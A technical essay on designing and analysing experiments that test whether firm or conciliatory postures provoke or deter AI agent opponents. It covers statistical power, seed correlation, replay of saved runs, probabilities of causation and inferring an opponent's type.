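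Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem about research on memory. Psychologists measured how often people recalled something, but wanted to know how much information they had stored. If the curve relating the two is unknown, an interaction in one may be absent or reversed in the other. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate this with a 100-kilometre drive. Increasing speed from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

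The same can happen with attack rates. Suppose firmness raises one type's rate from 10% to 25% and the other's from 50% to 75%. The second type's rate rises more in percentage points (25 against 15), but firmness triples the odds of an attack (the chance of an attack divided by the chance of none) for both types. A researcher will therefore find an interaction when working in percentage points but not when working in odds, and both results are correct.

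Changing the scale cannot remove a reversal as long as the new scale keeps the rates in the same order. In the running example, firmness raises the security-seekers' rate from 20% to 50% and lowers the expansionists' rate from 70% to 40%. Measured in odds, the security-seekers still rise, from 0.25 to 1, and the expansionists still fall, from 2.33 to 0.67.

Loftus called an interaction interpretable if the lines on its graph cross with either factor on the horizontal axis. This definition includes cases where the effect of firmness does not reverse. Suppose firmness raises the security-seekers' rate from 20% to 60% and the expansionists' from 40% to 50%. With posture on the axis, the lines cross, and the interaction is real on any scale, but there is no reversal because firmness provokes both types. If the rates instead go from 20% to 50% and from 90% to 60%, the effect of firmness does reverse,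 yet the lines do not cross with posture on the axis, because the expansionists' rate is higher under both postures. With opponent type on the axis and one line for each posture, the lines cross only if the effect of firmness changes sign.

The average effect of firmness is less secure than the reversal. *Buy three but get only two* holds that the smallest effect in a two-by-two analysis is always uninterpretable. In the running example, the smallest effect is the average effect of firmness, which is exactly zero in percentage points but slightly positive in the logarithm of the odds. A finding that firmness makes no difference on average therefore depends on the scale as well as on the mix of opponents.

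The protection also requires an outcome with only two values, such as attack or no attack. With an outcome like the number of bays lost, changing the scale can reorder the averages. Losing three bays in each of two runs is worse on average than losing none in one and five in the other (3 against 2.5). But if the harm grows with the square of the loss, the second pair of runs is worse (12.5 against 9).

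### How many runs

*Power* is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that really exists. To detect a difference between two conflict rates, each cell needs

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. Here z₁ is the cut-off for significance and z₂ depends on the power, being 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%. For an interaction, the bracket contains all four cells and the bottom line is the square of the interaction.

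The calculations below use the two-sided value of 1.96 for z₁, although 1.64 is permissible. Most readers expect a two-sided test, and it allows the experimenter to report an effect in the unexpected direction.

In the running example, the interaction is 60 points and the four terms in the bracket add up to 0.86. For 80% power to detect the interaction, the experimenter needs 7.85 × 0.86/0.36, or 19 runs per cell. But with 19 runs, each simple effect has only about an even chance of being significant. Establishing a reversal requires both to be significant, which will happen in only 26% of experiments even though the reversal is real.

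Two independent tests with 80% power each will both detect their effects 64% of the time, so each needs about 90% power to give a joint power of 81%. Detecting the expansionists' effect takes the larger sample, which is 10.5 × 0.45/0.09, or 53 runs per cell and 212 in all. With a cut-off of 1.64, 43 runs per cell would be enough. The next table repeats the calculation for other true rates.

| Security-seeker, conciliation → firmness | Expansionist, conciliation → firmness | Runs per cell for the interaction | Runs per cell for the reversal |
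|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 50% | 70% → 40% | 19 | 53 |
| 40% → 60% | 60% → 40% | 48 | 127 |
| 45% → 55% | 55% → 45% | 195 | about 520 |
| 20% → 50% | 50% → 40% | 45 | 385 |

When the two effects are equally large, detecting a reversal takes nearly three times as many runs as detecting an interaction. When they are unequal, as in the last row, the weaker effect determines how many runs the experiment needs. A strong spiral does not make weak deterrence easier to detect.

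The pilot used only the neutral defender, so the experimenter has to choose the rates for this calculation before seeing any results from the firm and conciliatory defenders. It is sensible to base them on the smallest effect that would matter in practice. If a change as small as 10 points in the attack rate would alter someone's choice of posture, the experiment needs about 2,080 runs.

### Why the rule of sixteen does not apply

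Readers who know some statistics may think 19 runs are too few for an interaction. The statistician Andrew Gelman has a well-known rule that estimating an interaction takes 16 times the sample needed for a main effect, which is the average effect over both groups. Gelman (2023) derives the number in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect, because the interaction compares four smaller groups instead of two larger ones. Gelman also assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. The ratio of the interaction to its standard error is therefore a quarter of the ratio for the main effect, and making up a factor of four takes 16 times the sample, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

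The second step is an assumption about the world, and the post's examples show how much the factor depends on it. If a treatment has an effect of 15 in one group and 25 in the other, the factor is 16. With effects of 10 and 30 it is 4, and with 0 and 40 it is 1. Continuing the series to −20 and 60 gives a factor of a quarter, so the interaction is easier to detect than the main effect. In the running example the main effect is zero, so the rule does not apply. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* makes the same point by sorting interactions into 12 kinds, partly by whether the second group's effect is smaller, absent or reversed.

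Gelman's warning still applies if the expected reversal does not occur. If firmness provokes both types, one by 15 points and the other by 25, the interaction is only 10 points, and an experiment planned to detect a 60-point interaction will almost certainly miss it.

With 20 runs per cell, the number Chupilkin used, a simple effect must be about 44 percentage points to be detected with 80% power, assuming each rate has the sampling variance of a 50% rate. Pooling Chupilkin's four models gives 80 runs per cell and lowers this to about 22 points. Significant results from small experiments also overstate the effect. If firmness changes the true attack rate by 10 points, from 45% to 55%, an estimate from 20 runs per cell must still reach about 31 points to be significant. Any significant estimate would therefore be at least three times the size of the true effect.

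### Ten games from one seed are not ten agents

All of these figures assume that runs are independent, which is often false with reinforcement-learning opponents. Two agents trained with the same rewards but different seeds may learn different habits, and an agent's habits affect every game it plays. An experimenter who trains one aggressive agent and tests it 1,000 times will learn very precisely how that agent behaves, but little about the behavior its rewards usually produce.

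The *within-seed correlation* measures how alike the games from one seed are. At 0, a seed's games are no more alike than games from different seeds. At 1, each seed always attacks or never does, so all its games after the first are redundant. If each seed plays m games and the correlation is ρ, the required number of games grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which statisticians call the design effect. With 10 games per seed and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The 53 runs per cell become about 197 games, which takes 20 seeds.

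| Games per seed | Design effect | Games per cell | Seeds per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 53 | 53 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 117 | 24 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 197 | 20 |
| 100 | 30.7 | 1,628 | 17 |

Going from 10 games per seed to 100 reduces the number of seeds required by only three, and no number of games will reduce it below 16. Since games usually take little compute and training takes a lot, about 10 games per seed is a reasonable compromise at this correlation. The correlation will differ between environments, so the pilot should include several seeds to estimate it.

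A comparison with very few seeds cannot give a convincing result, however clearly the groups differ. Suppose the experimenter trains three seeds for the firm defender and three others for the conciliatory one, and every seed in the first group produces a higher attack rate than any in the second. An exact permutation test calculates how often random labels would separate the seeds at least this well. There are 20 ways to divide six seeds into two groups of three, and two of them give a perfect separation, one in each direction. The two-sided p-value therefore cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.10. With four seeds in each group, there are 70 divisions, and the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029.

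### Testing each seed under both postures

The experimenter can halve the number of agents to train by testing every frozen opponent against both defenders. Using separate seeds for each of the four cells, with 20 per cell, would mean training 80 agents. If each opponent instead plays 10 games under each posture, 20 seeds of each opponent type will fill all four cells, for a total of 40 agents.

Pairing can also make the estimates more precise, because some seeds attack more than others under any posture, and comparing a seed with itself removes that difference. If seeds' tendencies to attack under the two postures have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the number of seeds needed from 20 to 12 per type, or 24 in all. With so few seeds, the normal approximation underestimates the number needed, so two more of each type would be prudent. But if the seeds that attack firm defenders most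 are the ones that attack conciliatory defenders least, the correlation is negative and pairing increases the number of seeds needed.

The analysis should then use one number per seed, the attack rate under firmness minus the rate under conciliation. If firmness had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. If five seeds all have differences with the same sign, the two-sided p-value is 0.0625, and with six it is 0.031.

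Studies often use the same seeds in every condition but don't report how results vary between seeds. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) ran five language-model agents in a simulated economy where generating text used up the energy they needed to stay active. The study used the same five seeds in every condition, so that differences in the available jobs could not explain the results. But it reported how often agents chose each action as a percentage pooled over all the runs, so a reader cannot tell whether all five seeds shifted in the same direction or one extreme seed produced the difference.

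Language-model opponents need no training, so the problem is smaller for them. If each run starts with fresh memory and the model and prompt stay the same, the runs are independent, and 53 runs per cell are enough to support a claim about that model with that prompt.

### A population of interacting agents is one run

Results also aren't independent if opponents can affect each other. If eight opponents share a depot with a firm defender, and one attacks and the others follow, the experimenter has observed one event rather than eight independent results.

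In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested what happens when identical agents talk to each other. In each run, they created eight copies of a Qwen model that differed only in a private briefing about how to divide a budget. In one condition, the copies discussed the budget in pairs for 30 rounds. In another, they had the same briefings but no discussion. Each copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, before and after.

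Answers changed much more among the copies that had talked. In a scenario about community grants, the five personality scores moved by a combined 1.68 points on average with discussion and 0.76 without it. A second scenario, about retraining workers, gave almost the same difference. Zheng and colleagues used one average per run as the unit of analysis, with eight runs with discussion and five without. In the grants scenario, every run with discussion showed more change than every run without it. Only one of the 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of eight and five puts the eight largest changes in the group of eight, so the p-value is 0.0008.

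They conclude that each interacting population counts as one replicate, however many agents it contains. The advice is sound, but their measurements support it less directly than the title suggests. The correlation between agents in the same run ranged from −0.079 to 0.129. At the highest value, treating the eight agents in a run as independent would overstate the sample size by a factor of 1.91, so 40 agents would count as about 21 independent ones. But that value came from a condition without discussion, and in the grants scenario the correlation was slightly negative when agents had a discussion. The experiment shows that interaction changes agents, but it doesn't show that interaction makes them more alike on this questionnaire. These correlations are also very rough estimates, because each condition had only five to eight runs.

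It is also unclear whether the social part of the interaction was responsible. When the copies used the same number of model calls to reason alone, their answers changed by 1.45 and 1.43 points in the two scenarios. This was closer to the result with discussion than to the result without it, and the difference from the result with discussion was not significant.

The better reason to count the population once is that its agents share a history. Opponents may respond to each other's attacks, so the experimenter cannot know in advance how strongly their choices will be linked. For the crossed test, the simplest solution is to give each opponent its own defender and depot. If the experiment is about crowds of opponents, each crowd counts as one run with one result, such as whether anyone attacked, and each cell needs 53 crowds.

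### What four models say about models in general

An experimenter who finds a reversal in one language model can repeat the test with three more to see whether they show it too. Whether the results need a correction for multiple tests depends on the claim. The claim that all four models show a reversal needs no correction, for the same reason that the two simple effects need none. The claim that at least one does needs a correction, because four tests with a 5% chance of a false alarm each can have an 18.5% chance of producing at least one. The stronger claim is also hard to establish. With 53 runs per cell, the test has about an 84% chance of detecting a real reversal in each model, so if all four have one, it will detect them all only about half the time.

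If all four models showed the reversal and were a random sample, the experimenter could be 95% confident only that more than 47% of models show it. Ten out of ten would raise this to 74%. But the models tested are never a random sample, since many models come from the same few companies and are trained on much the same text.

The average effect is just as uncertain. Suppose firmness raises the security-seekers' attack rate by 45, 40, 25 and 10 points in the four models, and each model has played enough runs to make these figures exact. The mean is 30 points, but the 95% confidence interval for the average over all such models runs from about 5 to 55. More runs would not narrow it, because all the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between models.

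Those differences can be large. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. They gave each model the same character description in different layouts, such as a paragraph or a table. Changing the layout shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points and another model's by 1 point. Someone who tested only the second model would have concluded that layout does not matter.

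Even thousands of runs can leave an interaction poorly estimated. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested whether teams of agents help weak models more than strong ones, using about 7,950 simulated conversations from six models, four of which entered the main analysis. The estimated slope of team benefit against model strength was −0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.51 to +0.68, so the benefit might fall steeply as models improve or might even rise. Differences between particular models on particular tasks obscured the overall pattern. Yang and Shi also note that in the earlier study whose rule they were testing, the corresponding interaction was no longer statistically significant after a correction for clustering.

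Zheng and colleagues ran into the same limit when they repeated their experiment with five more models. With three runs per condition, no single model could give a two-sided p-value below 0.10. But the average difference was positive in all five, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. That is reasonable evidence about the direction of the effect across similar models, but not about its size. For the crossed test, an experimenter who has a fixed budget and wants to generalise should likewise add more models once each has enough runs to show its own pattern. An experimenter who can afford only one or two models should name them in the claim.

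## Interpreting the result and assigning a cause to a single conflict

A crossed test yields two simple effects, one for each type of opponent, each with a sign and a margin of error. If the experiment worked as intended, the signs show whether firmness provoked or deterred each type in that game. But a design fault can also produce any pattern of signs, so the experimenter has to rule out such faults first.

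### Reading the signs

In the table, + means firmness raised the conflict rate, − means it lowered the rate, and 0 means it made no difference large enough to matter.

| Security-seeker | Expansionist | As a finding about the agents | As a design fault | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | − | Firmness frightens one type and restrains the other | The model is repeating the textbook | Test opponents whose payoffs contradict the textbook |
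| + | 0 | Firmness provokes fear but does not restrain greed | The prize is too large for the penalty to matter | Shrink the prize until the neutral attack rate is near 50% |
| 0 | − | Firmness restrains greed without provoking fear | The security-seekers never expected a first strike | Ask them how likely the firm defender is to strike first |
| + | + | The expansionists are afraid as well as greedy | Opponents take the firm posture for an attack already under way | Give the expansionists the threat probe, then ask what they expect if they hold back |
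| − | − | Punishment outweighs fear for both types | The security-seekers were not afraid | Give the security-seekers the threat probe |
| 0 | 0 | Posture does not influence these agents | They missed the posture, or a floor or ceiling left no room | Ask what they expect from each defender, and look at the neutral rate |
| − | + | The expansionists are the frightened type | Someone swapped two labels in the code | Repeat both probes on the agents that played the main test |

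A nonsignificant difference is not enough to conclude that posture has no effect on a type's attack rate. If a type attacks in 45% of 53 runs under each posture, the estimated effect is zero, but the true effect could be anywhere from −19 to +19 percentage points. Narrowing that range to ±10 points takes about 190 runs per cell.

If firmness raises conflict with both types of opponent, the experimenter should check the threat probe first. Expansionists that strike a threatening defender when they gain nothing by it are insecure expansionists, even if the experimenter didn't intend them to be. If they ignore the threat in the probe but still attack the firm defender more often, the posture itself is probably the cause. The firm posture described earlier should lead an opponent to estimate the chance of a first strike at near 50%. If an opponent's estimate is near 100%, it does not believe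 the promise not to punish restraint, and the experimenter should rewrite that promise and run the test again.

Two zeros can also come from a model's habits. Jervis pointed out that one side's behaviour can influence the other only if the other perceives it, and that perceptions are often inaccurate. But a model may perceive a posture accurately and still not act on it. Payne describes an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions by language models, in which OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even in hostile surroundings where cooperation was disastrous for them. Opponents like these would produce two zeros even in a well-designed test. The result would be true of the model but would be weak evidence about security-seekers or expansionists, because the model never took on either role.

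The earlier model predicts the seemingly absurd result in the bottom row if the experimenter gives the fear to the wrong type. On the logistic curve, firmness lowers the attack rate of the opponent that is neither greedy nor afraid from 11% to 1% and raises the insecure expansionist's from 94% to 99%. Someone who labelled these two "security-seeking" and "expansionist" would find that firmness makes security-seekers less likely to attack and expansionists more likely to. Both effects are small because one attack rate starts near 0% and the other near 100%, a pattern that warns that the fear may have been given to the wrong type.

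### From average effects to one conflict

Once the design has passed its checks, the same four conflict rates can also be used to reason about individual conflicts. In the running example, firmness raises the security-seekers' conflict rate from 20% to 50%. Suppose a firm defender and a security-seeker have fought. How likely is it that conciliation would have avoided the fight?

Suppose 50 of 100 security-seekers attack firm defenders, and 20 of the same 100 would have attacked conciliatory ones. Even if all 20 are among the 50, the other 30 attacked only because the defender was firm. So at least 30 of the 50 conflicts, or 60%, were spiral failures. The share could be as high as 100% if firmness restrained all 20 opponents that would have attacked a conciliatory defender.

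Of every 100 expansionists, 70 attack a conciliatory defender and 40 attack a firm one. At least 30 of the 70 conflicts with conciliatory defenders, or 43%, were therefore deterrence failures. The share cannot exceed 60 in 70, or 86%, because only 60 expansionists hold back against a firm defender.

These are instances of a general result. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the *probability of necessity* as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both occurred. With randomly assigned causes, its lower bound is

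1 − 1/RR,

where RR is the rate with the cause divided by the rate without it. Here RR is 50/20 = 2.5 for the spiral and 70/40 = 1.75 for the deterrence failure. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when RR exceeds 2, because the cause is then more likely than not to have been necessary. By that standard, firmness would be liable for a fight with a security-seeker. Conciliation would escape liability for a fight with an expansionist, although the true probability could still be well above one half.

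The bounds hold only if the experimenter assigned postures at random, so that the opponents under each posture were alike. An exact figure also requires an assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. Here it means that any security-seeker that would attack a conciliatory defender would also attack a firm one. Under this assumption, the probability of a spiral failure is exactly 60%. If the agents are frozen and always make the same choice in the same situation, the experimenter can check the assumption by testing each one under both postures.

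Tian and Pearl also assume that whatever determines the response stays constant. They consider this reasonable for a patient's susceptibility to a drug, but less so for people in an economy, who keep facing new influences. The assumption is hard to apply to a language model that samples its words at random, because there may be no fixed answer to what it would have done. If every security-seeker has a 20% chance of attacking a conciliatory defender, independent of what it did under firmness, then conciliation would have avoided 80% of the fights, which is within the bounds.

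The 60% lower bound is also only an estimate. With 53 runs per cell, its 95% confidence interval is about 27% to 78%, and the interval for the expansionists' 43% is about 17% to 61%. Estimating the first figure to within 10 points either way would take roughly 310 runs per cell. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) covers sample size for such quantities in general.

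### What narrows the bounds

Knowing the opponent's type narrows the bounds on the share of conflicts that were spiral failures. In an even mix of the two types, the conflict rate is 45% under both postures, so if the types are pooled, RR is 1 and the bounds run from 0% to 100%. When the types are separated, 50 of every 100 firm defenders meet security-seekers and fight 25 of them, and the other 50 meet expansionists and fight 20. At least 15 of the 25 conflicts with security-seekers were spiral failures, as were between 0 and 15 of the 20 with expansionists. The share over all 45 conflicts is therefore between 33% and 89%.

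*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds of this kind from measured characteristics of the cases. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens them with partial knowledge of what causes what.

Records of what defenders chose for themselves can also help, though they mislead on their own. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with invented data on a drug. In an experiment, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which suggests that only an eighth of the users who died would have lived without it. Outside the experiment, 2 in 1,000 of those who choose the drug die, and 28 in 1,000 of those who avoid it. Together, the two sets of data imply that every user who died would have lived without the drug, because the terminal patients, who would have died either way, had all avoided it.

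The same reasoning applies to defenders. Suppose that in 100 real disputes with security-seekers, 50 defenders chose firmness and had 20 conflicts, while 50 chose conciliation and had 15. Suppose also that the crossed test shows there would have been 20 conflicts if all 100 had been conciliatory. The conciliatory defenders account for 15 of these, so at most 5 of the firm defenders' conflicts would still have happened under conciliation. At least 15 of the firm defenders' 20 conflicts, or 75%, were therefore spiral failures. This calculation requires the opponents in the test to resemble those in the real disputes, which an experimenter can rarely guarantee.

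### Replaying a saved moment

These bounds describe a class of conflicts. To study a single conflict, the experimenter can rerun the interaction from a point before it began.

Historians cannot "rerun the tape of history" to test what caused a conflict, as Lebow (2000) notes in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*. His example is the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Many American officials and scholars believed that Khrushchev would not have sent them in 1962 if Kennedy had been firmer over the Bay of Pigs and Berlin, which would make the crisis a deterrence failure. Evidence that emerged under Gorbachev suggested that Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve. He expected an American invasion of Cuba and sent the missiles in secret because he feared the American navy would stop them. By the time this evidence emerged, the mistaken explanation had influenced other decisions, including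 intervention in Vietnam.

Because the agents are software, the experimenter can save the state of a run, restore it, change the defender's posture and let the same opponent continue. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this method to test whether one model can find the decisive mistake in another's failed task. They restore the task to the moment before the suspected mistake, replace that action, and let the original agent finish it five times. As a placebo, they do the same with the original action left in place, and they subtract that success rate from the first. This removes the successes that the agent would have had on another try without help.

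Conflicts need the same control. Experimenters notice a run because it ended in conflict, but the same position might have stayed peaceful on another try. In the earlier log from the robot depot, the defender conceded a bay in round 1, was firm from round 2 on and lost three bays in round 5. An experimenter could restore four moments from that log and run each posture 400 times from each one. The attack rates below are invented.

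| Restored to the start of | Defender behaves as in the log | Conciliatory from here on | Firm from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 60% | 14% | 48% |
| Round 2 | 62% | 15% | 60% |
| Round 4 | 70% | 45% | 71% |
| Round 5 | 85% | 83% | 86% |

Those who blamed the later firmness have a much stronger case than those who blamed the early concession. Continued conciliation from round 2 would have cut the risk from 62% to 15%, while steady firmness from round 1 would have cut it from 60% to 48%. The lower bound for round 2 is (62 − 15)/62, or 76%. By round 5, the defender's posture has little effect on the risk.

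Comparing the rows shows when the conflict became hard to avoid. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, defines the point of commitment as the last step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. Among the moments tested in the table, this is round 4. Shah warns that replaying from an early step also makes every later random choice again, so an irrelevant step can seem to matter. The control column accounts for this because its runs also make the later choices again.

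Replaying a conflict from a late round does not measure the effect of a whole posture. By round 4, the opponent has already seen two guards and a refusal, so a sudden change to conciliation may look like a trick. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) makes a related distinction between direct and total effects. Changing only what an agent is shown at a saved moment measures the direct effect of that information, while measuring the total effect of an earlier event requires a replay from before the event. To compare firmness with conciliation as policies, the experimenter therefore has to start each replay before the opponent first sees the posture.

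### Whether the replay is faithful

Copies of a run restored from the same saved state can agree with one another and still differ from the original, so their agreement is poor evidence that any of them matches it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed, but they diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that as well, every copy matched the live run.

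Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 replays passed all their checks. Resetting the random numbers before each step raised this to 68. Most of this 26-run gap came from differences in printed text, and it shrank to 4 runs when Liu and Lu compared only the final databases and test results. In those four, the databases differed even though the printed outputs and test results were the same. In a conflict between agents, a similar hidden difference could be a guard's position or an unread message.

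A replay's purpose determines how exact it must be. To estimate attack rates, restored runs only need to attack as often as the originals would have. Exact replay may not be possible anyway, since Shah notes that hosted models can vary even on the setting meant to remove randomness. To test the restored runs, the experimenter can return 200 runs to their opening position, leave the posture unchanged, and check that their conflict rate differs from that of fresh runs by no more than a margin chosen beforehand.

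Reproducing a run exactly would not show what the opponent would have done had the defender sent a different message, either. A local model with a fixed seed can repeat a run word for word, but once the defender's message changes, the same random numbers apply to different word choices and no longer correspond to the same decision. Replay gives the risks at a given moment, but the bounds still apply to any claim about what caused the single conflict that followed.

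### Inferring the type of an unknown opponent

Outside the laboratory, a defender usually doesn't know which type it faces. If someone has measured the conflict rates for both types in the same game, each encounter provides some evidence of the opponent's type. The table shows how strongly each outcome favours one type, and the probability that the opponent is an expansionist, assuming the two types were equally likely beforehand.

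| Outcome | Favours | By | Probability of expansionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict under conciliation | Expansionist | 70/20 = 3.5 to 1 | 78% |
| No conflict under conciliation | Security-seeker | 80/30 = 2.7 to 1 | 27% |
| Conflict under firmness | Security-seeker | 50/40 = 1.25 to 1 | 44% |
| No conflict under firmness | Expansionist | 60/50 = 1.2 to 1 | 55% |

A firm defender learns very little about its opponent's type from a conflict, because both types attack it at similar rates. When the defender is conciliatory, each conflict favours the expansionist by 3.5 to 1. If encounters are independent, the ratios multiply, so three such conflicts in a row shift even odds to 3.5³, or about 43 to 1, which is a probability of about 98% that the opponent is an expansionist. A firm defender would need 17 conflicts in a row to be equally certain that its opponent is a security-seeker.

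The probability that the opponent is an expansionist also depends on the starting odds. If only one opponent in ten is an expansionist, three conflicts under conciliation raise that probability to 83%. However, an expansionist has only a 34% chance (0.7³) of attacking three times in a row. Starting from even odds, two conflicts and one peaceful encounter give a probability of 82%.

### What probing costs

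In this example, a conciliatory posture adds no risk of conflict in the first encounter, because both postures lead to conflict 45% of the time against an opponent of unknown type. If that encounter ends in conflict, the opponent is 78% likely to be an expansionist. A second conciliatory encounter would then end in conflict 59% of the time and a firm one 42%, so probing again with a conciliatory posture adds 17 percentage points of risk. After two such conflicts, probing a third time adds 25 points.

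A defender could make a fixed number of conciliatory probes and then keep to the posture that suits the opponent's more likely type. One probe reduces the later conflict rate from 45% to 37.5%, half the improvement that perfect knowledge of the type would bring. Three probes reduce it to 34.8%. Compared with acting on the first result, however, the second and third probes together cause an extra 0.15 conflicts on average and prevent only 0.027 in each later encounter. A defender should therefore make them only if it expects at least six later encounters.

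Counting conflicts ignores how bad each one is. In Chupilkin's game, the first attack ends the game, so a defender never gets a second probe unless the game restarts. Crandall and Goodrich (2010) discuss the same difficulty for agents that cannot see each other's payoffs. They say that being open to compromise can bring high payoffs but is risky, and that being able to limit losses reduces the risk. In the depot, a defender could limit its losses by leaving one bay exposed and guarding the other five. However, an expansionist may hold back while the stakes are low and wait for a larger prize. The calibrated rates may not apply to the smaller prize either, so the experimenter would have to measure them again at those stakes.

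Firm probes also carry a risk, because they can permanently end cooperation without identifying the opponent's type. In an example from *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015), an opponent cooperates until provoked. Each provocation then has some chance of making it defect forever, 10% for one type and 50% for the other. If a player provokes the opponent once and meets permanent defection, the evidence favors the more easily provoked type by 5 to 1. Further play adds no evidence, because both types now behave identically.

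### When the opponent learns or pretends

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the opponent's type stays fixed and that, given its type, one encounter does not affect the next. Albrecht and colleagues prove that if the type is fixed and is among those considered, this method eventually predicts the opponent's behaviour correctly. They also show that it can fail badly when the type changes. If an opponent switches at random between a type that always chooses A and one that always chooses B, the calculation gives both types a probability of zero once both actions have appeared.

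Three conflicts in a row may also be weaker evidence than they seem. Van Evera defines a spiral as any conflict process that feeds itself. If the opponent remembers the first conflict and attacks again because of it, the second and third conflicts add little new information. In the extreme case, the first conflict makes the next two certain for either type of opponent, so the odds stay at 3.5 to 1 and the probability at 78%. An experimenter can avoid this problem by starting three fresh copies of the AI opponent, but a defender facing a deployed agent usually can't.

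Imitation causes the opposite error. Suppose an expansionist copies a security-seeker in early encounters and attacks a conciliatory defender only 20% of the time. Three peaceful encounters are then equally likely with either type, so the probability that the opponent is an expansionist should remain 50%. A defender using the calibrated rates would multiply three ratios of 2.7 to 1 in favour of the security-seeker and conclude that this probability was only 5%. The defender would therefore be most conciliatory when the expansionist stopped imitating a security-seeker.

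The opponent may also be of a type that the defender has not considered. For example, an opponent might attack in three conciliatory encounters and then in ten firm ones. The calculation compares only expansionists and security-seekers, so it gives an 82% probability that this opponent is an expansionist. But an expansionist would attack in all ten firm encounters less than once in 9,000 tries, and a security-seeker about once in 1,000. The opponent is probably an insecure expansionist, or one that attacks regardless of its incentives.

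*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) gives a way to test whether an agent's actions fit its supposed type. The method repeatedly simulates the actions that type would have taken in the same situations, scores how well the real actions fit, and rejects the type if they fit much worse than the simulated ones. A defender can run this test alongside its estimate of the opponent's type, and stop trusting the estimate if the test rejects the type. The method does not choose actions that would expose a wrong guess, so an expansionist that imitates a security-seeker perfectly will pass until it attacks.
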